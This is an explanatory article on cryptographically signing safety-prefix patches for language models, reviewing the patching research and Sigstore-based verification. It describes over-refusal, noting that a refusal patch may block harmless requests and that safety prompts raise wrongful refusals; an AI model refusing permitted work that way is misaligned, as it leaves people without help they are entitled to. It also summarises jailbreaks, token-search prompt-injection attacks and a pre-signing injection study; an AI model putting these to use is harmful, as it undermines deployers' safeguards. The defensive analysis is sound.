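# Signing and verifying safety patches for AI models

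## Safety patches, signatures and what each can prove

A safety patch is a small file that corrects unsafe behaviour in a language model already in use, without replacing the model. The company that released the model (the vendor) makes and distributes the patch, and the organisation that runs the model (the deployer) adds it to its own copy. Developers of ordinary software ship small fixes between major versions, and Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language model safety in *Patching LLMs Like Software*. Their patch is a safety prefix, a short block of learned numbers that the deployer's software places in front of every input. For Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the patch file is 4.71 MB and the model is about 13 GB. On a 100 Mbps connection, the patch downloads in under a second and the model in about 19 minutes. Arif and colleagues describe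 a vendor that can use a safer reference model but cannot easily give it to customers, perhaps because of licensing, and so sends them a patch that imitates the safer model's behaviour.

A deployer who receives a safety patch needs to know who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether it will make the model safer. The last is a different kind of question because the answer depends on what the model does once the patch is in place.

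How a patch file arrives gives little assurance that it is genuine. Ordinary software has app stores, package managers and automatic updaters, but *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that there is no well-established way to push patches to deployed models, and that people who run a downloaded model offline may never hear of an update. A patch might come from a model hub, a support portal or an email. Reading the file doesn't help much either. A programmer can see which lines of code a software patch changes, but the prefix for Llama-2-7B is about 200,000 numbers with no readable meaning. Because those numbers precede every input, an attacker who substituted their own patch could influence every answer the model gives.

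### Digests, keys, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. Different files with the same SHA-256 digest must exist, because there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair, so comparing two files' digests is as good as comparing the files themselves.

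A digest alone doesn't show where a file came from. If the vendor's download page lists both the patch and its digest, an intruder who can replace the patch can also replace the digest, and the two will still match.

A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys, two mathematically linked strings of data. The vendor keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a patch, the vendor runs a procedure that takes the private key and the file and returns a short signature, σ, which travels with the file. The deployer then runs a second procedure that needs only the public key:

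- σ = Sign(private key, file)
- Verify(public key, file, σ) = accept or reject

Verification succeeds when the file is unchanged and the public key matches the private key that signed it. Nobody knows a feasible way to produce a valid signature for a different file without the private key. A simpler method, the message authentication code, uses one secret key both to make the check value and to test it. This works well when the same party does both, but a vendor with a thousand customers would have to give them all the key, and any customer could then forge a patch for the others.

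An intruder could still offer the deployer a false public key under the vendor's name, along with a patch that verifies against it. A certificate guards against this by providing a signed statement, from a party the deployer already trusts, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. The deployer checks the certificate with the trusted party's public key, then checks the patch with the vendor's. This chain of checks must end in a key that the deployer accepted without a further signature, such as one that came with the operating system.

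Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer released a library for signing AI models, and Google recommends signing them with a set of tools called Sigstore. Sigstore ties signatures to a login identity, so developers don't have to guard a secret key for years, and it records the signatures in a public log.

### Four claims about one file

It is easy to hear "this patch has a valid signature" as "this patch is good". At least four separate claims are in play:

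- Integrity: the file is bit for bit what the signer signed.
- Identity of the signer: the key that made the signature belongs to the party named.
- Provenance: the patch came about in a stated way, from stated data, by a stated process, for a stated base model (the released model to which the deployer applies it).
- Safe behaviour: the base model running with the patch behaves more safely than before, and the patch has not introduced new faults or undone earlier fixes.

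A valid signature, with a certificate for the key, establishes who signed the patch and that it has not been altered since. This holds only while the private key stays secret. Anyone who copies the key can sign patches that verify exactly as the vendor's do.

Google says the aim of model signing is to let users verify that the model in an application is exactly the one its developers created. It also claims in its announcement that every user can trust the model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. That claim is reasonable if "trust" means confidence that nobody tampered with the file, but too strong if it means confidence in how the model behaves, because an honest vendor with perfectly secure machines can still train a bad patch.

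A patch file alone doesn't record how it was made, so to establish provenance the vendor has to write a separate statement and sign it. Software developers already have formats for this. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes one of them, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), whose provenance statements record who built a piece of software, the instructions and parameters they used, and the digests of the components that went into it. A similar statement for a safety patch could give the digests of the base model, the training data and the training script. If someone later discovered that an attacker had poisoned a data set, deployers could look up which patches had used it.

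A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a statement and that it has not been altered, but not that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact. Kainan and Hershman (2026) make this point in *Agentic process evidence* about signed records of what AI coding agents did, and it applies to signed statements generally.

Descriptions of model add-ons are sometimes wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined public LoRA adapters, a larger kind of add-on that adjusts a model's internal layers. It excluded two of six files listed as adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a second set of four files, for a Mistral model, two failed a version check. Ten files from a public hub are a small sample, and a vendor patching its own model should know which model that is. But if the publishers had signed their descriptions, the signatures would have verified despite the mistakes.

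Omissions are harder to spot because all the evidence present may be valid. Miao, Dai and Li (2026), in *H-CRSPV*, studied releases of adapters and merged models in which the party submitting the evidence also chooses what to submit. They built 36 test releases with required evidence missing. A checker that looked only at what it received accepted all 36. Their system, in which an authority fixes the list of required evidence beforehand, rejected all 36 and accepted six complete releases. A deployer reading a provenance statement likewise needs an independent list of what the statement should contain. Miao and colleagues' result concerns the completeness of the evidence, and they expressly exclude model quality from what their system establishes.

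Nothing described so far shows that a patched model behaves safely. Verification uses only a file, a signature and a public key. It never runs the model, so the result cannot depend on what the model does. If a vendor signs one patch that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and another that, through a labelling mistake, makes it comply with them, both will verify.

Some experimental evidence for how much this matters comes from a neighbouring field. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested groups of AI agents in which one agent turns a user's request into a list of requirements and other agents then make a decision that has to respect the list. When an attacker changed the list on its way between agents, groups with unsigned lists violated the requirements 79.2% of the time, while groups with signed lists never did. The researchers then inserted one hostile line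 before the signing step. The share of runs ending in a decision that broke the user's requirements rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with the model Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In every bad run under this attack, the list was already corrupt when the software signed it.

These percentages don't measure how often patches go wrong, because the study tested lists of requirements rather than learned prefixes, and it used synthetic tasks with exact right answers. Nobody has such answers for everything a patched model might say. A fault in the vendor's data or training would likewise enter before signing, and the signature would then preserve it until the patch reached the deployer. Chen and colleagues also tried checking the lists before signing. The check stopped every injected attack but refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests,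 depending on the model. The test was also favourable to the check, since the researchers had drawn its word lists from the same templates as the attacks.

Evidence about whether a patched model behaves safely has to come from running or analysing it. Arif and colleagues, for example, sent 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to a version of Mistral-7B that they had deliberately made too compliant. An automated judge rated 70.0% of the responses unsafe without the patch and none unsafe with it. This is evidence that the patch works for those requests, that judge and that model, but it does not rule out harm elsewhere. The same researchers also found that training a patch against a second fault could bring back part of the first. A vendor can sign a report of such tests, and Google hopes to extend model signing to evaluation results. The signature would establish who issued the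 report and that nobody had changed it, but not whether the tests were good or the vendor had reported them honestly.

### Origin of the question and later work

In the conclusion to the first version of their patching paper, from November 2025, Arif and colleagues listed "cryptographic signing/distribution of patches" and "formal guarantees on safety preservation" as separate items of future work. Safety preservation here means that, under stated conditions, a patch adds no new unsafe behaviour and undoes no earlier fix.

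It is right to treat signing a patch and formally guaranteeing its behavior as separate problems, because solving the first completely would not bring the second any closer. Signing mostly means applying known cryptography to a new kind of file. A formal guarantee would have to cover inputs that nobody has tried, which a test on 320 requests, or even 320,000, does not do.

The conclusion of the revised version mentions neither item. The limitations it lists are the need for a reasonably safe reference model and open questions about stronger attacks that adapt to the patch. The revised paper still presents the patch as something vendors distribute and customers apply, so the practical need remains.

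As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a signing scheme made specifically for safety patches, though vendors may have private arrangements. There are several related schemes, and a vendor could use some of them.

Signing whole models is the most developed of these. Google's library does this, and *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) presents a prototype that signs the digest of a saved model with Sigstore. Before loading the model, the serving system checks the digest, the signature, and whether the accompanying metadata meets the deployer's policy, for instance on approved training data. A patch is also a file, so it could go through the same steps.

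*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes software that checks a model add-on, a LoRA adapter, inside a hardware-protected environment. The software compares the adapter's digest with an approved value, then checks that the adapter has the expected structure (392 matrices of the right shapes and types, in the case tested). These checks protect an adapter at the point of use, but the paper does not cover how a vendor would issue one to many customers and later replace it.

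*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes a signed, shared feed of known attack patterns for tools that screen the inputs of language models. This is the scheme closest in purpose to signing safety patches, although it does not sign changes to a model. A single publisher signs each release with a private key kept offline, so an intruder who takes over the download server still cannot sign a false release. A vendor of safety patches could copy that arrangement almost unchanged. The "signatures" in the title of *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) belong to a method for working out where an adapted image model came from by querying it, and do not involve cryptographic keys.

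A vendor could sign a safety patch today with general-purpose tools. But a patch does nothing on its own, and its effect depends on the exact base model it is applied to and on any other patches running with it. A deployer also has to know whether a newer version has replaced the patch. A signature on the patch file doesn't cover these facts unless the vendor includes them in what it signs.

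## How a learned safety prefix is made and applied

A language model computes with numbers, so its software first turns text into numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. In Llama-2-7B, the table has 32,000 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, so a question of 30 tokens enters the model as a grid of 30 rows and 4,096 columns. The model's layers process the grid and produce a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

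A safety prefix is a matrix P added to the top of this grid. It has ℓ rows and d columns, where d is the length of one embedding. If E is the grid for the user's input, the model receives [P; E]. Arif and colleagues normally use 50 rows, so the 30-token question becomes a grid of 80 rows.

While an ordinary embedding always stands for a token in the vocabulary, a row of P can be any list of 4,096 numbers. Most such lists correspond to no text, so nobody can read a prefix. The rows still affect the answer because each position in the grid can use information from earlier positions, and the prefix comes first.

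To apply the patch, the deployer loads the base model and P, then sets the serving software to put P in front of every input. This doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, so removing the prefix restores the original model exactly. Because the prefix is the same for every request and nothing comes before it, the software can process it once and reuse the result.

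A vendor could also package the vectors as new tokens in the model's vocabulary. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, using five learned vectors that make a model ignore instructions hidden in the documents it processes. They note that a server can handle requests with and without the vectors in the same batch.

The general technique, called prompt tuning, dates from 2021. The safety prefix goes in only at the input, whereas a related method, confusingly called prefix tuning, inserts learned vectors at every layer of the model.

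### Training the prefix

The vendor needs the base model M, a safer reference model M′ and a set of prompts. Ideally, the patched model would give every possible next token the same probability as the reference model does. The usual measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution p and a patched distribution q over the tokens v, it is

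- KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The divergence equals zero when the two distributions match. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and only two first tokens are possible, "Sorry" and "Sure". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 1.15. A prefix that moves the base model's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 reduces the divergence to about 0.04.

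The ideal prefix has the smallest average divergence over the training prompts x:

- P* = argmin over P of the average of KL( M′(· | x) ‖ M(· | [P; x]) )

The average covers only the vendor's prompts, so this objective does not directly constrain how the patched model answers other prompts. A prefix that minimized the objective would also make the patched model copy the reference model's mistakes.

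Arif and colleagues approximate this objective in two stages. In both, the training software calculates how a small change to each number in P would alter a loss, then adjusts P to reduce the loss without changing the model's weights.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The reference model answers each prompt, always choosing its most probable next token, and the software trains P to make the base model give the same answer. If the answer's tokens are y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

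- L_SFT = −Σ log M(y_t | [P; x], the tokens before y_t)

If the reference model assigned all its probability to one choice at each step, this would equal the KL divergence at that step. The first stage therefore keeps the reference model's top choice and discards the probabilities it assigns to the alternatives.

The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer comes from the reference model and the rejected one from the base model. Let m⁺ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer in the patched model, and let m′ be the same difference in the reference model. After a little rearrangement, the loss is

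- L_DPO = −log σ( β (m⁺ − m′) ), averaged over the pairs

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant, 0.1 in the main experiments. The loss is about 0.69 when the patched model favours the safe answer by the same margin as the reference model, and it approaches zero as the patched model's margin grows. DPO usually takes m′ from an earlier copy of the model being trained. Arif and colleagues take it from the safer model, so the vendor needs that model's probabilities as well as its answers. A vendor can read the probabilities from its own model, but another company's service may return only text.

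Neither stage worked well alone. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced fluent text but left toxicity close to the base model's, and the patched model favoured the safe answer in only about half the pairs. DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent. The researchers measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a separate language model assigns the text high probability.

Two filters remove poor training pairs. If S is a risk score that rises with harm, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, a pair has to meet both conditions:

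- Sufficient margin: |S(y_l) − S(y_w)| > τ_margin
- Acceptable winner: S(y_w) < τ_winner

The margin filter drops pairs in which the answers are about equally safe. The winner filter drops pairs in which the preferred answer is itself harmful, so that the prefix doesn't learn to choose the milder of two bad answers. For toxicity, the thresholds were 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the margin filter uses the absolute difference between scores, a pair with a preferred score of 0.45 and a rejected score of 0.10 would pass both filters with its labels the wrong way round. A vendor copying the recipe can prevent this by requiring S(y_l) − S(y_w) itself to exceed the margin.

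Before training, the researchers copied the prefix's initial vectors from the embeddings of a short instruction such as "Generate a safe response". In the toxicity tests, 82% of prompts then produced no toxic output, compared with 34% when training started from random numbers. Longer prefixes also lowered the average toxicity score, from about 0.28 with 10 vectors to 0.24 with 50 and 0.14 with 100. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 halved the score, with some loss of fluency.

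### File size and training cost

Fifty vectors of 4,096 numbers contain 204,800 parameters, about 0.003% of the number in Llama-2-7B. They take up about 0.4 MB at 16 bits per number, or 0.8 MB at 32 bits. The reported file is 4.71 MB, and Arif and colleagues don't explain the difference. The file may contain other material such as the table used to split text into tokens, or data left over from training. They also use 4.71 MB as the patch size for a 70-billion-parameter model, although embeddings in Llama-2-70B are twice as long. The patch is tiny compared with the model by any of these figures, but a vendor should know what the other 4 MB contain before signing the file.

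Training the toxicity prefix took about 1.7 GPU-hours and 1,079 examples. The reference model, which other researchers had already made and released, took about 96 GPU-hours and 24,576 pairs of answers. Arif and colleagues present this as a 56-fold saving in training time. The comparison is fair for a vendor that already has a safer model, but a vendor without one has to train the reference model first.

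### Toxicity and gender bias

For toxicity, the researchers used the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. They trained on 90% of the prompts and tested on the rest. The models usually wrote five continuations of each test prompt, and Perspective API, an automated scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored them for toxicity. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

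The patch reduced the toxic rate from 99.2% to 12.5% on Llama-2-7B and from 98.3% to 45.8% on Llama-3-8B. The reference model for Llama-2-7B had a rate of 46.7%, so the patched model was less toxic than the model it was imitating. One likely reason is that the researchers generated 25 answers per prompt and used the reference model's least toxic one as the preferred answer in each training pair, so the prefix was trained on less toxic answers than the reference model usually gives.

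The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In another table of the same paper, the Llama-2-7B rate falls from 92.5% to 18.3%, with 26.7% for the reference model, and the Llama-3-8B rate falls from 85.8% to 23.3%. A later experiment gives 43% for a toxicity patch on Llama-2-7B. That experiment used 25 continuations per prompt, which gave the model more chances to produce a toxic one and may explain part of the difference. The test set was also small, at 120 prompts, so a measured rate of 12.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 20%. All the figures show a large improvement, but they are too uncertain for a vendor to promise customers a particular rate.

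The two Llama models kept most of their general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Llama-2-7B fell from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama-3-8B from 66.0% to 65.9%. A third model, Aya-23-8B, lost more.

One measure of gender bias was the share of generated sentences that contained a gendered word such as "he" or "her". On Llama-2-7B, the patch cut this share from 29% to 1%. A second measure compares the probabilities the model gives to female and male words, with zero meaning an even balance. The patch lowered this score from 0.67 to 0.47, while the reference model reached 0.36. The patch therefore removed gendered words more thoroughly than it removed the imbalance in the model's probabilities.

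The published examples also suggest that, as a side effect, the patch makes the model give similar answers to different prompts. The patched Vicuna-7B continued an opening about a friend who likes grey by saying that the friend "is very social and outgoing", and it produced almost the same passage for a friend who likes collecting, including the love of travel and the creative sense of humour. Two examples are weak evidence, but a stock paragraph with no gendered words would score perfectly on the first measure regardless of the prompt.

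### Refusing harmful requests

The HarmBench test described earlier, in which Mistral-7B's share of unsafe answers fell from 70% to zero, also covered Gemma2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers weakened all three models by fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions without safety examples, and made the reference models by fine-tuning on safe refusals. They then trained a 50-vector prefix for each weakened model and sent all versions the same 320 requests.

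LlamaGuard-3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated 68% of the answers from the unpatched Gemma and Llama models as unsafe, and none from the patched ones. When the models were given a written safety instruction instead, it rated 40.3% of Gemma's answers, 28.1% of Llama's and 57.4% of Mistral's as unsafe.

The patches also blocked three kinds of jailbreak, which are techniques for getting a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. One used a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, another added a string of tokens chosen to make compliance more likely, and the third used ready-made templates. Each attack succeeded on all 100 sampled behaviours without the patch and on none with it. However, the attacks were fairly limited, since the rewriting model had five attempts per request and the token attack was a simplified version of a stronger method.

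Zero failures in 320 requests is a strong result, but the true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 1%. The researchers used LlamaGuard-3 both to judge the results and to filter the training data, keeping a pair only if it rated the preferred answer safe and the rejected answer unsafe. If LlamaGuard-3 misses some kinds of unsafe answers, the prefix may have learned to produce them, and the test would count them as safe. Perspective API had the same two roles in the toxicity experiments. A second judge or a sample of human ratings would help catch such errors.

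Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. For each of the three models, the table gives the patched model and the reference model the same perplexity to four decimal places, for example 9.2847 for both versions of Mistral-7B. A copying error seems more likely than identical answers throughout, because the examples printed for Mistral-7B differ by a few words. In the comparison of starting points, the paper gives a 98% safety rate for the Mistral-7B patch, which implies that 2% of attacks succeeded.

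The largest gap is that the refusal patch wasn't tested on harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 0% on HarmBench and on all three jailbreaks. The training recipe gives some reason to worry about this. For the refusal patch, it pairs harmful prompts with refusals and doesn't describe any harmless prompts with helpful answers, so a model could fit the data well by refusing every request. The MMLU scores don't settle the matter because they are for the toxicity patches.

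Safety instructions are known to cause wrongful refusals. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, asked eight chat models 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, matched so that both kinds used the same verbs. One pair asked how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. Llama-2-chat complied with none of the harmful questions even without a safety prompt, so adding its official one only raised its refusals of harmless questions, from 4% to 21%. In the models' internal states, safety prompts pushed both kinds of question towards refusal and did little to help the models tell them apart.

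Learned prompts can have the same problem. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) describes models that handle images and text. With a learned safety prompt, these models often refused both harmful and harmless requests once their answer began with a word such as "I". The paper's remedy includes a separate detector that decides when to insert the prompt. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points to two suitable tests for a refusal patch, XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist of harmless requests that sound risky. An overcautious model might, for example, refuse to explain how to kill a computer process.

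### Independent evidence

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these patches. All the tested models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on the much larger models vendors now release. But other groups have used the same mechanism for related purposes.

Zheng and colleagues turned written safety prompts into learned vectors. Their training data labelled each question as harmful or harmless, and the loss pushed the model's internal state towards refusal for the harmful questions and away from it for the harmless ones. Training that started from the official Llama-2 safety prompt reduced compliance with harmful requests on the AdvBench benchmark from 10.3% to 1.4%, without lowering scores on a test of general helpfulness. A vendor making a refusal patch could also train it on harmless examples.

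Chen and colleagues tested their five vectors on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. To keep the models useful, they left half the training examples free of attacks and used the original model's answers as the targets. In their largest test, with more than 31,000 samples, hand-written hidden instructions succeeded 0.24% of the time on average with the vectors in place, compared with 0.20% to 0.51% for defences that retrain the model and more than 11% for the other defences that leave it unchanged. These results are good evidence that a few vectors can change behaviour across many different tasks.

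Their results were much weaker against an attacker who used the model's internals to search for an effective string of tokens. The attack's average success rate fell only from 95.2% to 48.8%. Hidden instructions are a different problem from harmful requests, but this result gives reason to doubt that a refusal prefix would still hold the success rate at 0% against the full-strength token attack. Anyone who downloads an open model and its patch has what they need to mount this attack.

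Applied work has also begun to use this mechanism. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a system that uses PEFT, a common library for small add-ons to models, to put 20 such vectors in front of the input to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

### LoRA adapters and written prompts

A vendor that wants to ship a small correction could send a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. For a weight matrix W in one of the model's layers, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. A W with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers. A vendor could also send a paragraph of instructions for the deployer to place before each request.

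Arif and colleagues trained LoRA adapters and a prefix for Llama-2-7B on the same toxicity data, using the same two stages. They also tried the written instruction "Generate safe responses". The toxicity score is the highest among a prompt's continuations, averaged over the prompts. The unpatched model scored 0.78.

| What the vendor ships | Trained parameters | Training time | Added time per answer | Toxicity score |
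|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | none | none | not reported | 0.81 |
| Safety prefix, 50 vectors | 0.2 million | 1.70 hours | 2.5% | 0.24 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 2.00 hours | 22.5% | 0.24 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 2.14 hours | 24% | 0.21 |

The prefix reduced toxicity almost as much as the larger adapter (69% versus 73%) with about 200 times fewer parameters. It saved much less training time than that ratio suggests, because training either add-on requires backpropagation through the whole model.

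The adapter's extra running time largely disappears if the deployer adds BA to W once, before serving any requests. This produces a changed copy of the model. A prefix is easier to switch on and off, because removing the merged adapter means restoring the original weights.

The comparison with written prompts is less convincing because the written prompt was so short. Zheng and colleagues found that longer official prompts could work very well on some models. The official Llama-2 prompt reduced Orca-2's compliance with harmful questions from 54% to 2%. But results varied widely, and one Mistral model complied with 55% of harmful questions when given a shortened version of that prompt. A fair test would compare the prefix with the best written prompt the vendor could find for the same model and count wrongful refusals for both.

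Retraining is another option when fine-tuning has damaged a model's safety, as in the refusal experiments. *Safety at One Shot* reports that training such a model on a single safety example fully restores its safety without making it less useful. Retraining changes the model's weights, so the vendor would have to distribute new weights or ask each deployer to do the training.

One remaining advantage of written prompts is that deployers can read them before use and remove any sentence that doesn't suit the setting. A hospital could see that a prompt forbids all discussion of drug doses. If a prefix had the same effect, the hospital would find out only by testing the patched model or when a doctor complained.

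## Signing a patch and checking the signature

Suppose a vendor has trained a refusal patch for its model M and sends version 1 to a hospital, which uses M to answer questions from its staff. The patch is a folder of three files: `prefix.safetensors` holds the learned vectors, `settings.json` holds the settings for inserting them, and `notes.txt` describes what the patch is for.

If the vendor signed each file separately, someone could combine the vectors from one version with the settings from another, and every signature would still verify. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the same weakness in signing the parts of a whole model separately. A working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), which avoids this problem by putting one signature over a list of all the files. *An Introduction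 to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the format. OMS accepts files of any type and size, so a vendor can use it unchanged for a patch.

### Making the signed bundle

The signing software computes a digest of each file. It then writes a manifest, which lists each file's path next to its digest, and hashes the digests together to get a root digest that identifies the whole patch. Next it puts the manifest in a statement, signs the statement and saves the result as a Sigstore bundle. The bundle is a separate file, named `model.sig` by default, so signing leaves the patch files unchanged.

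The statement uses a general format from in-toto, an open-source framework for signed claims about software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields. For version 1 of the refusal patch they would contain the following, with invented digests cut short:

| Field | Contents for version 1 |
|---|---|
| `_type` | identifier of the in-toto statement format |
| `subject` | name `refusal-patch-v1`, root digest `5b0e…` |
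| `predicateType` | identifier of the model signature format, version 1.0 |
| `predicate`, under `serialization` | whole files, hashed with SHA-256 |
| `predicate`, under `resources` | `prefix.safetensors` `7c1e…`, `settings.json` `a94d…`, `notes.txt` `03f8…` |

Published descriptions of this layout disagree about where the paths and digests go. The introduction to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) puts them in `subject`, while the reference page for the same library, Sigstore's *model_signing*, puts them in `predicate`. The table follows the reference page. hsiangjenli's tutorial, *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, describes the same arrangement and mentions the resources list and the serialization information. None of these fields identifies the exact copy of M that the patch is for, so the vendor has to add that.

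Before signing, the software puts the statement in an envelope format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). The envelope's `payload` field holds the statement and `payloadType` identifies its format. The signature covers both:

- σ = Sign(private key, PAE(payloadType, payload))

PAE (pre-authentication encoding) joins the two parts, each preceded by its length. An attacker therefore can't relabel the statement as another kind of document, or move bytes from one part to the other, without invalidating the signature. The envelope stores σ under `signatures`. The finished bundle contains the envelope (`dsseEnvelope`), the version of the bundle format (`mediaType`) and the material needed to check the signature (`verificationMaterial`), such as a public key or a certificate.

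*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible and calls a second signature at publication worthwhile. If the vendor signed only at publication, an insider could alter the vectors between training and publication, and the signature would cover the altered version.

### Verifying the bundle

The hospital receives the folder and the bundle. Its software then makes four checks:

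1. It checks that σ matches the contents of the envelope. If this fails, the list of digests is worthless, because anyone could have written it.
2. It checks that the signer is the one the hospital expects.
3. It computes the digests of the files on the hospital's own disk.
4. It compares them with the signed list. A changed, missing or added file counts as a failure.

Sigstore's library does all of this with one command, but the hospital has to specify the signer it expects, since the library has no sensible default. A script that used the public key or certificate inside the bundle would accept a bundle from anyone, because an attacker would enclose their own. The hospital should get the vendor's key or signing identity separately, perhaps with the contract, and never from the email that delivers the patch.

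Hashing treats the files as plain bytes, so the hospital can finish every check before any program opens the patch. This matters for formats such as pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded. CoSAI mentions that an organisation may have a policy of refusing pickle files, which makes sense even when the signature is valid.

Deployers can tell the software to skip certain files. IBM's instructions for its Granite models, for example, skip two version-control items. The signature doesn't protect skipped files, so the hospital should allow only the exceptions it understands. An attacker could also replace the verification software with a version that accepts everything, so NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends comparing the downloaded tool's digest with an expected value.

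### Establishing who signed

OMS lets the vendor identify itself with a bare key pair, a certificate chain or a login account. The hospital's signature check normally works the same way with all three, and either passes or fails. The methods differ mainly in how the vendor can recover if its signing credentials are stolen.

With a bare key pair, the hospital stores the vendor's public key and needs no outside service. If someone steals the private key, the hospital will accept the thief's patches for as long as it trusts the matching public key. To recover, the vendor has to send every customer a new public key by a route the thief doesn't control, and each customer has to remove the old one. The signature carries no trusted date, so customers can't tell which patches were signed before the theft, and the vendor has to sign its current patches again with the new key. Sigstore's library can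 also use a key stored in a hardware device. This makes the key much harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the signing computer could still use the device to sign a forged patch.

With a certificate chain, the hospital stores the root certificate of the authority that vouches for the vendor's key, sometimes through an intermediate authority. If someone steals the vendor's key, the authority can revoke the vendor's certificate and issue another, and the hospital keeps the same root. Revocation helps only if the hospital's software checks for it. NVIDIA's published steps for verifying its models don't include this check, and a hospital network cut off from the internet may be unable to perform it. It would be worse if someone stole the authority's key, because the thief could create certificates in the vendor's name until every customer replaced the root. A self-signed certificate has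 no authority behind it, so it gives little more protection than a bare key.

The SolarWinds attackers inserted their code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. Better protection for the key would not have stopped them, although CoSAI gives the attack as an example of what leaked signing keys can lead to.

Keyless signing avoids long-lived keys. The name is slightly misleading, because the method does use a key, but only for a short time:

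1. A vendor employee or an automated release system logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the login.
2. The signing software generates a temporary key pair. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate tying the public key to the login identity.
3. The software signs the statement and records the event in Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
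4. The software discards the private key, and the certificate soon expires.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The hospital can verify the signature after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. The bundle contains a copy of this evidence, so the hospital doesn't have to contact the log, but it needs the current public keys of Sigstore's services.

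The hospital has to specify both the signer's identity and the identity provider. If the vendor signed through GitHub and the hospital's software is set to accept only Google, verification fails. An automated release system can have a very specific identity, which on GitHub includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch. The hospital can therefore require that a patch be signed by the vendor's release process rather than by an individual employee.

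Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who takes over the vendor's login account can get a new certificate and sign as the vendor. Once the vendor regains the account, the forgeries stop, and customers can keep trusting the same identity. Patches signed during the takeover will still verify because their certificates were genuine, so the vendor has to tell customers which ones to reject. If the hospital accepts only the release system's identity, a stolen employee password may not be enough to forge a patch, though an attacker who can edit the release workflow could make it sign one. The vendor also depends on the identity provider and Fulcio, since a break-in at either could give an attacker credentials in the vendor's name.

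A small vendor has good reason to choose keyless signing because it would have no long-lived key to manage. A vendor that already runs a well-protected certificate authority would gain less convenience, but without the log it would have no public record of what others sign in its name.

### What the transparency log detects

Rekor is a transparency log, a public record. Anyone with a valid signature can add entries, but nobody is supposed to remove them. Such logs use a Merkle tree. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root digest remains. Changing any old entry would change the root.

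To prove that an entry is in the log, the log operator supplies the neighbouring digest at each level between the entry and the root. A log with about a million entries has 20 levels, so the proof needs only 20 digests. The hospital's software combines them with the entry's digest and checks that the result equals the root the operator signed. Sigstore's library performs this check automatically.

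A thief who wants a keyless signature to pass this check therefore has to leave a public record of it, and so does an insider who secretly signs a patch with the company's identity. A vendor that watches the log can spot an entry under its identity that it didn't make and warn its customers.

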